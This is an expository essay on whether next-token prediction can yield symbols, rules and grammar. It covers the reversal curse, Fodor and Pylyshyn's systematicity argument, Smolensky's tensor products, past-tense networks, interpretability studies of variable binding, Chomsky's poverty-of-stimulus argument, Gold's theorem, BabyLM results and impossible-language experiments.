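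### Learning a fact in one direction

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". This failure, which they named the "reversal curse", seems to depend on the order in which models predict tokens.

The objective makes this failure easy to understand. Suppose a text contains the sentence "The first mayor of Elmford was Ada Wren". A next-token model learns to predict the name from the description, but it predicts the description before seeing the name, so this sentence doesn't train it to go from "Ada Wren" to "the first mayor of Elmford". LLaDA trains in both directions because it sometimes has to restore the description while the name is visible.

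According to Nie and colleagues, LLaDA performs consistently in both directions. It did better than GPT-4o, a more powerful model in most respects, at completing poems in reverse. However, LLaDA differs from a next-token model in both its objective and its attention, which can also draw on later positions that ordinary language models block. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of the loss and the attention pattern. The training data matter too, since text that also stated the fact in the other order would train a next-token model in that direction.

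Text-diffusion models also solved the star graphs on which ordinary next-token training failed. So the order of prediction helps to explain one-way recall and some failures of planning, while in-context learning and most benchmark performance don't require left-to-right prediction. LLaDA's success is evidence that these abilities don't depend on predicting the *next* token. It doesn't show how much they depend on prediction in general, because LLaDA still learns by predicting missing tokens in human text.

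### From failure to incapacity

A surprising failure doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks an ability altogether, though critics often take it as proof. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, which is what the speaker does on a particular occasion with limited memory and attention. English speakers get lost in long nested sentences even though they know English grammar.

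McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, and they explicitly reject the claim that the models can't do them. When they asked GPT-4 to decode step by step, its accuracy rose substantially, though it still did best on the common shifts. A score of 2% on a direct question therefore understated what the model could do with a better method.

People make some of the same mistakes. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. They suspect that people decoding a cipher would also sometimes turn "owl" into "own". Most people find it much harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, although they know the order of the letters. McCoy and colleagues didn't test people on the same tasks as the models, but they expect probability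 to affect people less than models, especially on tasks with a fixed rule.

The distinction between competence and performance could excuse any failure if we applied it freely. To call a mistake a failure of performance, we should be able to name an obstacle and show that removing it helps. For "owl" and "own", the obstacle could be the influence of the more likely sentence. It is harder to find one that explains why GPT-4 could decode a shift of 3 but not a shift of 2. Both tasks require the same steps, so a general rule learned for one would work for the other. The failure with 2 therefore suggests that when GPT-4 answered directly, its success with 3 came from having learned that particular shift rather than the general rule.

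The reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" may fail to produce A when asked about B, allows a similar test. If the model succeeds when "A is B" is in the prompt, it can reverse the statement, and the problem lies in storing or retrieving the fact. If it fails there too, that would be better evidence that it can't make the inference.

### Explanations fitted after the fact

A well-known weakness of explanations by purpose is that people can usually invent one for whatever they observe. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised their colleagues for assuming that every trait of an organism is an adaptation, and for accepting plausible stories about its purpose as evidence. Someone could similarly explain every success of a language model as useful for prediction and every failure as a side effect of prediction.

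McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that teleological explanations can mislead and don't expect them to account for everything. Their main defence is that they derived their predictions from the training problem before designing experiments to test them. We have only their account of that order, but the predictions were specific enough to test. They would have been wrong if GPT-4 had decoded text shifted by 2 letters as well as text shifted by 3, or had sorted numbers much better in one direction than in the other.

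McCoy and colleagues did come up with some of their explanations after seeing the results. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web text they examined, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that its training text may have contained a different mixture of documents. Their retest of o1 was also a less risky test of their approach than the original experiments. Before reporting the results, they noted that training for reasoning might remove the effects of probability, but that next-word prediction might preserve them. When o1 improved and still showed some of the effects, they regarded both findings as consistent with their approach. To make a riskier prediction, they would have had to say beforehand how much each kind of training should matter.

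Text-diffusion models such as LLaDA offer another test of the Bayesian argument behind the second prediction. The argument doesn't depend on left-to-right order, so these models should also decode likely sentences better than unlikely ones. If they didn't, the argument would be missing something about how next-token models produce these errors.

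## Whether learned associations can do the work of symbols and rules

In the cipher tests, GPT-4 could decode text shifted by 3 letters but rarely text shifted by 2, although the same rule covers both. Classical cognitivists have expected failures like this from neural networks since the 1980s. They hold that thinking is the manipulation of structured symbols by rules, and that a rule applies to any symbol of the right kind. Their opponents, the connectionists, hold that thinking arises in networks of simple units whose connections change with experience. If the classical cognitivists are right, a system that learns which tokens tend to follow others must either lack something that thought requires or have acquired symbols and rules in the process.

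### The classical argument

Human thought is productive, meaning that people can form an unlimited number of new thoughts. Anyone who understands "She knows that it's raining" can also understand "He believes that she knows that it's raining". Thought is also systematic, in that someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

Compositional structure would explain both features. If the thought consists of symbols for John, Mary and loving, arranged by a rule, then the same symbols and the same rule also produce the reverse thought. By contrast, a tourist who has memorised a phrase book may be able to say one of the two sentences but not the other. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn turned this into a dilemma for connectionists:

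1. Human thought is systematic, and a theory of the mind has to explain why.
2. The explanation is that thoughts have reusable parts, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged.
3. A network without such structure could learn "John loves Mary" without "Mary loves John", so it does not explain why thought is systematic.
4. A network with such structure merely implements a symbol system, as a computer chip implements a program.
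5. So connectionism is either inadequate or no rival to the classical theory.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes two common replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn. One is that specialised networks can be more systematic than they claimed, and the other is that people can be less so. For instance, people's knowledge of the world interferes with their judgment of whether an argument is valid, so their reasoning depends on content as well as form.

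Premise 3 also concerns what a network could learn, but a trained network may be systematic anyway. English text puts most names both before and after verbs like "loves", so treating names alike should improve a network's predictions. Fodor and Pylyshyn would answer that this makes systematicity an accident of the training text, when it should follow from how minds are built. That is a reasonable demand on a theory of human minds, but it doesn't tell us whether a particular language model is systematic.

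### Smolensky's alternative

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky rejected premise 4. He argued that a network's distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern over many units, can have a non-classical kind of compositional structure. He published his method, the tensor product representation, in 1990. He also co-wrote *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which explains the method and tests it on current models.

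Suppose a network represents John by the numbers (1, 2) and Mary by (2, 1). If it represents a sentence by adding up its words, both sentences about love give (3, 3), and the network has lost track of who loves whom. Smolensky's solution is to give each role a pattern too, say (1, 1) for the subject and (1, −1) for the object. The tensor product multiplies every number for the person by every number for the role, which gives a small table. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

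$$\text{John loves Mary:}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{Mary loves John:}\quad \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

We can find the subject of the first sentence by multiplying each row by the subject's pattern, adding up the row and halving the result. This gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which together represent John. Every number in the final table depends on both people, so no single part of it is a symbol for John, but this calculation still recovers him.

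Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that this isn't enough. In a classical system, the symbol for John is present whenever the system has a thought about John, and it helps cause what happens next. They argued that in Smolensky's table, John is only a way of analysing the numbers, and it is the numbers that cause what happens next. Smolensky accepted that symbols and rules describe a network only approximately. He compared them to Newtonian mechanics, which describes everyday objects very accurately, though quantum mechanics is more exact. On his view, a network should mostly behave as if it followed rules but sometimes depart from them.

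### Ringed, rang and wrung

The English past tense became the main test case. Most verbs add "-ed", and about 150 to 200 are irregular, often in families such as "sing, sang" and "ring, rang". In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to turn the sounds of a verb's stem into the sounds of its past tense. It had one layer of adjustable connections and no built-in rule. They trained it on ten common verbs, mostly irregular, and then added 410 more. Like many children, the network at first got the common irregular verbs right, then produced forms like "comed", and later got them right again.

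In 1988 Steven Pinker and Alan Prince examined the network's output and design. The network got many unfamiliar regular verbs wrong, sometimes bizarrely, giving "membled" as the past tense of "mail" and "squakt" for "squat". Since it received only sounds, it had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense. Its childlike stage of errors came just after its training vocabulary jumped from 10 verbs to 420, and Pinker and Prince found no such jump in what children hear.

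They also objected to how the network represented a word, as a set of triples, each made up of a sound and its two neighbours. Two words of the Australian language Oykangand, "algal" and "algalgal", contain the same set of triples, so the network could not have told them apart. It could also have learned to reverse the sounds of every word, which no human language does to form a past tense.

Later networks avoided many of these problems. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman (1993) trained a network on a gradually growing vocabulary, and it made errors like children's. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a modern network that reads and writes sounds one at a time. It learned the verbs in its training set almost perfectly and got nearly all new regular verbs right. A year later, Maria Corkery and two colleagues retrained the same kind of network from different random starting weights.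 The past tenses it favored for invented verbs varied between runs and matched people's less well than the earlier work had suggested.

So a network can learn the regular past tense from examples, and Pinker and Prince's list of errors applied to one early design. This does not yet refute them. Pinker later argued that people use a rule for regular verbs and an associative memory for irregular ones, and a network that inflects both correctly could have either one mechanism or two. All these networks learned from pairs of stems and past tenses, so none was a next-token predictor.

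### Infants and the need for variables

Gary Marcus extended the dispute to patterns that don't depend on particular words. In 1999 he and three colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of artificial three-syllable sentences. Some infants heard an ABA pattern, as in "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti". The infants then heard sentences with new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants looked longer when the new sentence broke the pattern they had heard, which psychologists take as a sign of surprise.

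Marcus argued that the infants must have learned a relation between variables, something like "the third syllable is the same as the first, whatever that is". The models he criticized included a type of network that learns by predicting the next item in a sequence. If such a network has a separate unit for each syllable, it can learn that "ga" comes back after "ga ti". What it learns doesn't carry over to a new syllable such as "wo", because training has never adjusted the connections for that syllable's unit. Marcus accepted that a network could be built to operate on variables, but thought that such a network would implement symbol manipulation, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had said.

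Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman answered that infants already have months of listening experience before the experiment. They first trained a network to tell whether successive syllables were the same, and it then handled the patterns with new syllables. Marcus objected that their training signal already contained the rule because it indicated which syllables matched. But Seidenberg and Elman's point about earlier experience also applies to language models. Nearly all of a model's tokens appeared many times in pretraining, so an unfamiliar ABA sequence is new only as a combination.

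### Learning to recombine commands

Millière and Buckner point out that it is nearly impossible to be sure a test combination is new to a large language model. Artificial languages avoid this problem because researchers decide which combinations to withhold from training.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni ran such a test in 2018 with SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands and the actions they stand for. "Jump twice", for example, means JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks to translate commands into actions. When they withheld commands at random, the best network got 99.8% of the new ones right. When the test commands required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best score was 20.8%. In the hardest test, the training data included "jump" only by itself, but included other verbs in combinations such as "walk twice". The best network got only 1.2% of the new combinations with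 "jump" right, which is a very clear example of the classicist's premise 3.

According to Millière and Buckner, transformers have since reached good to perfect scores on such tests through changes to the architecture or additional training examples. In 2023 Lake and Baroni tried meta-learning, in which a network practises on many related tasks to learn how to learn new ones. In each training episode, an ordinary transformer received a few examples in a miniature language and had to interpret new phrases. Word meanings changed between episodes, so the network had to work them out from the examples. Lake and Baroni gave similar problems to 25 people. In one, "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant repeating something three times, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. People gave the systematic answer about 81% of the time, and the network about 82%.

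The network's mistakes also resembled human ones, but Lake and Baroni had included errors of that kind in its training answers. After suitable practice, it also got almost all the new combinations with "jump" right, but it failed every time on action sequences longer than those it had practised. The network had learned to be systematic in the way its practice rewarded, but it had not become productive in general.

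The networks in both studies produced their answers one symbol at a time, but Lake and Baroni trained them to translate commands rather than continue ordinary text. Griffiths and colleagues argue that next-token prediction on varied text provides some of the same practice, since a model that learns from examples in its prompt is also learning how to learn. They also cite a finding that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had syntactic structures that appeared in none of its training sentences. This is a kind of productivity, but by itself it does not show whether the network uses symbols to build the new structures.

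### How a predictor learned to use variables

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) studied a network trained only to predict the next token. Variable binding is the ability to connect a variable with its current value. Each training text was a short program with 16 assignments, such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", followed by a question about one variable and its answer. To find z, the network had to trace it back through q to b. These chains had up to four steps, and the programs also contained other chains as distractors. The network had 37.8 million weights and trained on 450,000 programs.

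At first the network learned only that the answer was a digit, and got about 12% right. It then learned a shortcut: answering with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. Long chains tended to start near the top, so this raised accuracy to 56%. Much later the network learned to follow the chains, and its final accuracy on new programs was over 99.9%.

To test how the network did this, the researchers replaced the small part of its internal activity that encoded a number with the corresponding activity from when it processed another program. The answer changed as predicted in 92.17% of cases, and in 87.08% when they instead replaced the part that encoded a variable's name. This suggests that the network stored names and values separately and used both, much as a computer uses the addresses and contents of its memory. But linear probes could recover only about 31% of the variables'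 current values at the end of a line. The network seems to have passed along the information it needed for the question without keeping a complete record of the program.

When the answer was on the first line, the network still tended to use its shortcut, and it failed on programs much shorter or longer than those in training. When the answer was further down, it could follow chains of up to 13 steps, although no chain in training had more than four. So the same network followed a general rule in some cases and a superficial habit in others, depending on where the answer was.

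### Marcus's patterns in a language model

Marcus's ABA and ABB patterns have become a standard test of what happens inside language models. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave them to Llama3-70B, a Meta model trained mainly by next-token prediction on ordinary text. Given two examples of a pattern made from random tokens, the model completed a third correctly 95% of the time.

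They traced this to three groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads in early layers compare the tokens in each example and mark the last one as an A or a B, whatever the token is. Heads in the middle layers use these marks to predict whether an A or a B comes next. Later heads find the token that plays this role in the unfinished example, and the model outputs it.

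Evidence for the marks came from pairs of prompts whose examples ended in the same token, which played the role of A in one prompt and B in the other. Copying the activity of the early heads from one prompt into the other shifted the model's answer towards the first prompt's pattern. Since the token was the same in both, the activity must have carried information about its role. This is close to the variable that Marcus said the task required, and nobody had designed the model to have one.

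Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked what makes a network learn such a mechanism. They trained small transformers to predict the token that completes an ABA or ABB pattern after a single example. They then changed the internal mark from A to B, or the reverse, and measured how often the network switched to the answer that the other pattern requires (the flip rate).

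| What they varied | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens | close to 100% |
| Patterns (with 100 tokens) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens that always had the same role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

In the last row, every token always played the same role, so networks could solve the training task by remembering which tokens were As and which were Bs. They got nearly all new problems of the same kind right, but with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, they failed when the researchers reversed the tokens' roles.

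The architecture mattered much less. A plain multilayer network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps. This is evidence that a network can learn variables without special machinery for them. However, the plain network used the same learned code for a token at every position and in its output, which makes copying a token easier. Also, Li and Webb's transformers marked the roles in a similar way to Llama3-70B but applied the pattern by a different method.

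### Smolensky's structure in trained networks

Smolensky proposed his method as a way for people to design networks that represent structure. McCoy and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks arrive at it by themselves. They fitted a tensor product formula to a trained network's internal activity, replaced the activity with the formula's output, and checked whether the rest of the network still produced the right answers.

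The technique worked well on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. When the formula described each letter's role by its distance from both ends of the list, average accuracy was at least 97% for every combination of task and architecture. Describing each letter by its neighbours, as in Rumelhart and McClelland's network, always worked less well, even though it allowed 729 possible roles instead of 21, so greater flexibility doesn't explain the first formula's success. For networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant, the formula needed no information about order.

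The researchers then tested GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. Replacing its representations of the input with those produced by the formula lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on average. The researchers could also edit single parts of a representation. When they changed the 3 in "−2 + 3 × −4" to an 8 inside the network, the model's answer changed from −14 to −34. They could move "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject in the same way. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer about 90% of the time.

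These edits are relevant to Fodor and McLaughlin's objection. If the role of "polite" were only the researchers' way of analysing the numbers, changing that role should not reliably change the output in the right way. A classicist could still object that the edit changes many numbers at once, and that those numbers, rather than the role, cause the output to change. But the same objection would apply to a symbol in a computer's memory, which consists of electrical charges.

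A network could also pass these tests by storing a separate item for every combination, such as "John as subject". To rule this out, the researchers fitted the formula on lists that lacked certain combinations, such as C in third place, and then used it on lists that contained them. The formula could only work on these lists if the network combined letters and positions in a regular way. It did much better than guessing for most of the small networks, and it also generalised well to large language models' representations of lists and simple sentences.

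The evidence has limits. The researchers had to propose the roles themselves, and a formula that fits may contain more structure than the network uses. GPT-OSS, like Claude, has also had post-training. The researchers found similar structure in six other models, including the base models GPT-2-XL and Pythia. But that experiment used a separately trained network to read the sentences back from the internal activity, so it didn't show that the models themselves use the structure.

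### Who would be right

If predictors learn symbol-like operations, both sides can cite the result as support. A classicist can say that networks became good at these tasks by acquiring what Fodor, Pylyshyn and Marcus said they lacked. A connectionist can say that the networks acquired it from experience, with ordinary learning rules and no symbols built in. These claims are compatible because the first is about what the networks acquired and the second is about how they acquired it.

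The evidence favours the connectionist view that symbols don't have to be built in, at least for the simple tasks that researchers have analysed. A classicist could reply that the structure came from the training data, because programs, mathematics and human language come from people who, if the classical theory is right, already think in symbols. Griffiths and colleagues agree that training on such material seems critical. Drawing on Marr's levels of analysis, they suggest that symbolic systems describe the problem a mind or a network has to solve, while neural networks may better describe how it solves it. On this view, the success of neural networks weakens the old argument from systematic behaviour to symbols in the head, because systems without built-in symbols now show similar behaviour.

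That argument depends on how the networks work internally, as Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge. If the networks succeed because they have learned to use symbols, their success is no evidence that people manage without symbols. The later findings of McCoy and colleagues and of Li and Webb therefore support the classicist position, although some of the same researchers wrote the 2025 paper. The findings don't show that symbols are necessary, because networks trained on less varied data learned other solutions that worked on everything resembling their training data.

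The dispute over premise 4 is still partly about words. People who agree on every measurement might still disagree about whether a network "implements" a symbol system, because philosophers have not settled what a language of thought requires. The word "merely" is also questionable, because a theory of how a network comes to have variables, and why it sometimes fails to use them, explains things the classical theory assumes.

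Smolensky's claim that symbols are only an approximation is easier to test. A true variable works equally well whatever fills it. GPT-4's decoding depended on how likely the sentence was, so its method did not treat all contents alike. The formula experiments also fit his view. The separate network often reconstructed complex sentences considerably better from the formula's version of a language model's activity than from the model's own activity. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the models have the structure but implement it noisily. Whether human thought is also approximate in this way is harder to test, because nobody can replace a single role inside a person's head and see whether the sentence changes.

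## Whether grammar can be learned by predicting words

The debate over whether word statistics can yield a grammar is older than the one over symbols in neural networks. In 1948 Claude Shannon produced imitation English by hand. He picked a word in a book, turned to another page, read until he found the same word, and copied the word after it. He then repeated the process with the copied word. One result begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer that the character", where each word fits the one before it but the whole is not a sentence.

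### Colorless green ideas

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Noam Chomsky argued that statistics about word sequences could never distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. He compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Presumably nobody had ever said either sentence or any part of one, so a statistical model would have to reject both on the same grounds. Yet English speakers recognise that only the first is grammatical, though both are nonsense.

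This argument assumes that a statistical model gives no probability to anything it has not seen. Pereira (2000) points out in *Formal grammar and information theory* that this is true only if the model's probabilities are the raw frequencies in its training text. Alan Turing and I. J. Good had developed a way to reserve some probability for unseen events, which Good published in 1953, four years before Chomsky's book.

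Pereira also tested Chomsky's example. His model predicts each word from the previous one through a hidden class $c$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid c)$$

The phrase "green ideas" may never appear in the training text. But "green" and "new" come before many of the same words, so training gives them similar classes, and any example of "new ideas" also makes "green ideas" more probable. The classes also save space, since a model with 50,000 words and 16 classes needs about 1.6 million numbers, whereas a table of all word pairs needs 2.5 billion.

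Pereira trained a 16-class model on newspaper text without labels for nouns or verbs. The model assigned Chomsky's grammatical sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one. That is an average factor of about 21 for each of the four pairs of adjacent words, ignoring the probability of the first word.

This refutes Chomsky's claim about the two sentences, but it doesn't make probability a measure of grammaticality. Every additional word lowers a sentence's probability, so a long grammatical sentence can be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. A model that looks only at neighbouring words would also accept much of Shannon's imitation English. People also rely on more than counts of word pairs. *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously Revisited* (Reali, Dale and Christiansen, 2005) reports an artificial-grammar experiment in which people could recognise grammatical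 sequences even when none of the word pairs had occurred in training.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's broader argument concerns how little children have to learn from. It is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus:

1. Children master the grammar of their language within a few years.
2. The sentences they hear are compatible with infinitely many grammars, and adults rarely tell them which sentences are ungrammatical.
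3. Children nevertheless arrive at the same complex rules as one another.
4. A learner without built-in constraints specific to language would not reliably do so.
5. So children are born with such constraints, which Chomsky called Universal Grammar.

The standard example is how English speakers form questions. A child who hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" could conclude that they move the first "is" to the front. That rule turns "The dog that is barking is hungry" into the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause, which requires knowing how the sentence is structured. Simple questions fit both rules, yet children seem to choose the correct one.

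Pereira accepts that a learner needs constraints to avoid fitting its limited data too closely, but he objects to the claim in premise 4 that these must be specific to language. Statistical learning theory shows that a general limit on a model's complexity can also allow it to generalise. Pereira adds that, according to a 1996 study by Geoffrey Pullum, the sentences children supposedly never hear are fairly common. A learner might still need to hear more of them than a child does.

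### What Gold proved

People often cite E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem as a proof of premise 4. Gold imagined a learner that receives an endless list of correct sentences from a language, which eventually includes every sentence of that language. After each sentence, the learner guesses a grammar. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. Gold proved that no learner can succeed for every language in a family that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

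Suppose, for example, that one language allows at most one "very" before "good", another allows at most two, and so on, and that one more language allows any number. A teacher repeats sentences with no more than one "very" until the learner guesses the first language, as it eventually must if it can learn that language. The teacher then adds a sentence with two, waits for the learner to guess the second language, and keeps raising the number forever. The teacher eventually presents every sentence of the language with no limit, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on that language.

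The theorem shows that learning from correct sentences alone requires some restriction on the possible languages, but not that the restriction must be specific to grammar. If the learner knew that any limit was at most ten, it could always guess the smallest language that fits what it has heard and would eventually be right.

Gold's learner must also succeed with every possible list, including one designed to mislead it, and it cannot learn from how often sentences occur. A learner that assumes its sample is typical can treat absence as evidence. If 10% of sentences had more than three "verys", the chance of hearing none in 100 sentences would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Next-token prediction uses this kind of evidence, since words that don't occur lose probability. Pereira cites a 1969 result by James Horning on learning grammars with probabilities, which uses a general preference for simpler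 grammars. However, the result doesn't establish how much data a learner would need, which is the crucial question for children.

### Elman's networks

In 1990 Jeffrey Elman tested what a network could learn about grammar from prediction alone. His network received one word at a time, along with a copy of its own previous internal activity, which gave it a form of memory. He trained it to predict the next word in 10,000 short sentences, such as "woman smash plate", drawn from a vocabulary of 29 words. Each word had its own input unit, so the encoding didn't indicate that "woman" and "man" were similar.

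Elman then averaged the network's internal activity for each word and grouped the words by how similar these averages were. The nouns separated from the verbs, and within the nouns, animate things separated from inanimate ones, with further groups for people, animals and food. The network was never given these categories; they emerged because words of the same kind tend to come before and after similar words.

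Elman's 1991 study added relative clauses and subject-verb agreement. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the verb "feed" has to be plural because of "boys", although the singular "Mary chases" comes in between. The network learned to predict verbs of the right number in such sentences. Elman had to begin with simple sentences and raise the share of complex ones in stages from 0% to 75%, because the network failed when it received the full mixture from the start. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut later found that similar networks could learn without this gradual introduction.

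Elman's languages were tiny, and his networks were open to Marcus's objection about new words. But the networks had no grammar built in, and they learned word classes and agreement across a clause by training on the same task as today's base models.

### What infants pick up

Infants also track which sounds follow which. Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport (1996) played eight-month-olds two minutes of artificial speech made from four invented words, including "golatu" and "daropi", with no pauses between them. Within a word, the order of syllables was fixed, so "la" always followed "go". After the end of a word, any of the other three words could come next, so each possible next syllable had a one-in-three chance.

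The infants then heard either the invented words or sequences that crossed a word boundary, such as "tudaro", which joins the end of "golatu" to the beginning of "daropi". They listened to the boundary-crossing sequences almost a second longer on average, which suggests that these sounded less familiar. A follow-up in 1998 made the two kinds of sequence equally frequent, so the infants could not use frequency to tell them apart. The linguist Zellig Harris, who taught Chomsky, had suggested that a listener could find word boundaries from such regularities.

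These experiments show that infants can learn from the statistics of speech. But finding words in a stream of syllables is much simpler than choosing the right rule for forming questions, and the infants might have remembered familiar chunks without predicting anything.

### Three claims about language models

In 2023 Steven Piantadosi revived the dispute in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, arguing that the models can serve as theories of language. Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in the *New York Times* that such programs reveal little about human language because they learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility".

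Roni Katzir replied to Piantadosi that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. In a later paper, Katzir and Danny Fox objected that the models don't separate what is correct from what is likely, according to the summary in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025). A speaker can tell whether a sentence is odd because it is ungrammatical or because nobody would mean it, but a model gives the sentence a single probability that reflects both kinds of oddness.

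Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald take a position between Piantadosi and his critics. They think language models can inform linguistics without replacing it. In their 2026 response to commentators, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, they criticise what they call the "String Statistics Strawman", the idea that language models can't be linguistically competent because they are statistical models that learn from strings of words, as Shannon's were. They also warn against assuming that research on the models has reached its limits.

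Much of this disagreement comes from treating three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. The weakest is that a system without built-in grammar can learn grammar from text. Current language models are very strong evidence for this, since they write grammatical English and their designers gave them no grammar. But they are trained on trillions of words, so they don't show that a child's experience would be enough.

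A stronger claim is that children learn grammar by predicting words. A model trained on as little language as a child hears could make this more plausible, but two learners can reach the same grammar in different ways. The remaining claim is that the trained model is itself a theory of language. Having learned a grammar isn't enough to make it one, since adult English speakers have learned English grammar and aren't theories of it. A theory should also explain why human languages have the structures they do.

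### Training on a child's supply of words

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from a realistic amount of language. Its standard tracks allow under 10 million or 100 million words, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026). Ten million words is roughly what children hear in their first two to five years.

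The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. People tested individually chose the expected sentence about 89% of the time. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best scores on the 2026 leaderboard as of 6 May were 80.75% for English after training on about 100 million words, and 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese after training on 50 million words each. Each language had a separate test.

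So models can learn a good deal of grammar from a child-sized amount of text, though their scores are still below those of people. But the leading entries in the first three years were not ordinary next-token predictors, and their data were not very childlike. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, give these details:

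| Leading entry | What it learned to predict | Transcribed speech | Speech from conversations with children |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT (2023) | Hidden words | 56% | 11% |
| GPT-BERT (2024) | Hidden words and next words | 19% | 10% |
| AMLM-Hard Decay (2025, 10 million words) | Hidden words | 58% | 0% |
| Simple Diffusion (2025, 100 million words) | Hidden words | 58% | 29% |

Models that restore hidden words, as LLaDA does, can also use later words, which a listener has not yet heard. The 2024 winner also trained partly on Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by another language model. Models usually train on the same data several times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Ten passes over 100 million words amount to a billion words of training. The organisers of the early challenges replied that people can keep learning from remembered conversations, but Bazin and colleagues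 find no justification for equating this with repeated training.

More realistic training has not consistently improved the models. Bazin and colleagues report mixed effects from developmentally realistic text. Putting simple sentences before complex ones, as Elman did, has not reliably helped either. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 9.6 million words of conversations with children and tested them on the question rule. The networks' answers fitted the incorrect rule, which is based on word order, better than the correct one. This result supports premise 4 for those networks, but it doesn't show that the missing constraint must be specific to language.

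The organisers conclude that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from a human-scale amount of data, though not yet by cognitively plausible means (Wilcox et al., 2025). According to *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026), a model trained on so little data depends heavily on its inductive bias. Even if the model scored perfectly, researchers would therefore need independent reasons to think that children have a similar bias.

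### Languages nobody could speak

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull's claim about impossible languages is easier to test, because researchers can make such languages by scrambling real text. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on English from the BabyLM data and on altered versions of it. In some versions, they shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or in a fixed order that depended on the sentence's length. In others, they reversed all or part of each sentence, or placed a verb's ending four words after the verb.

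They compared perplexity, which is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Ordinary English always had lower perplexity than the shuffled versions. Random shuffles were the hardest to learn, followed by the fixed shuffles for each length. Reversed English came much closer to ordinary English, and moving the verb endings made little difference overall, though the models predicted the endings better in their natural position.

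Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that the hard-to-learn languages were simply random or more complex. Learning a language with a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length means learning many word orders at once. They find it much more significant that the models learned some impossible languages almost as easily as English.

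Probability theory supports part of this reply. By the chain rule, multiplying the conditional probabilities of a text's words gives the same result forwards or backwards. An ideal predictor would therefore achieve the same loss on reversed English as on English, and on any scrambled version that can be exactly unscrambled. If a trained network learns English more easily, the reason must be its inductive bias or its limited training. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 is biased towards languages in which words that predict each other are close together, as they tend to be in human languages.

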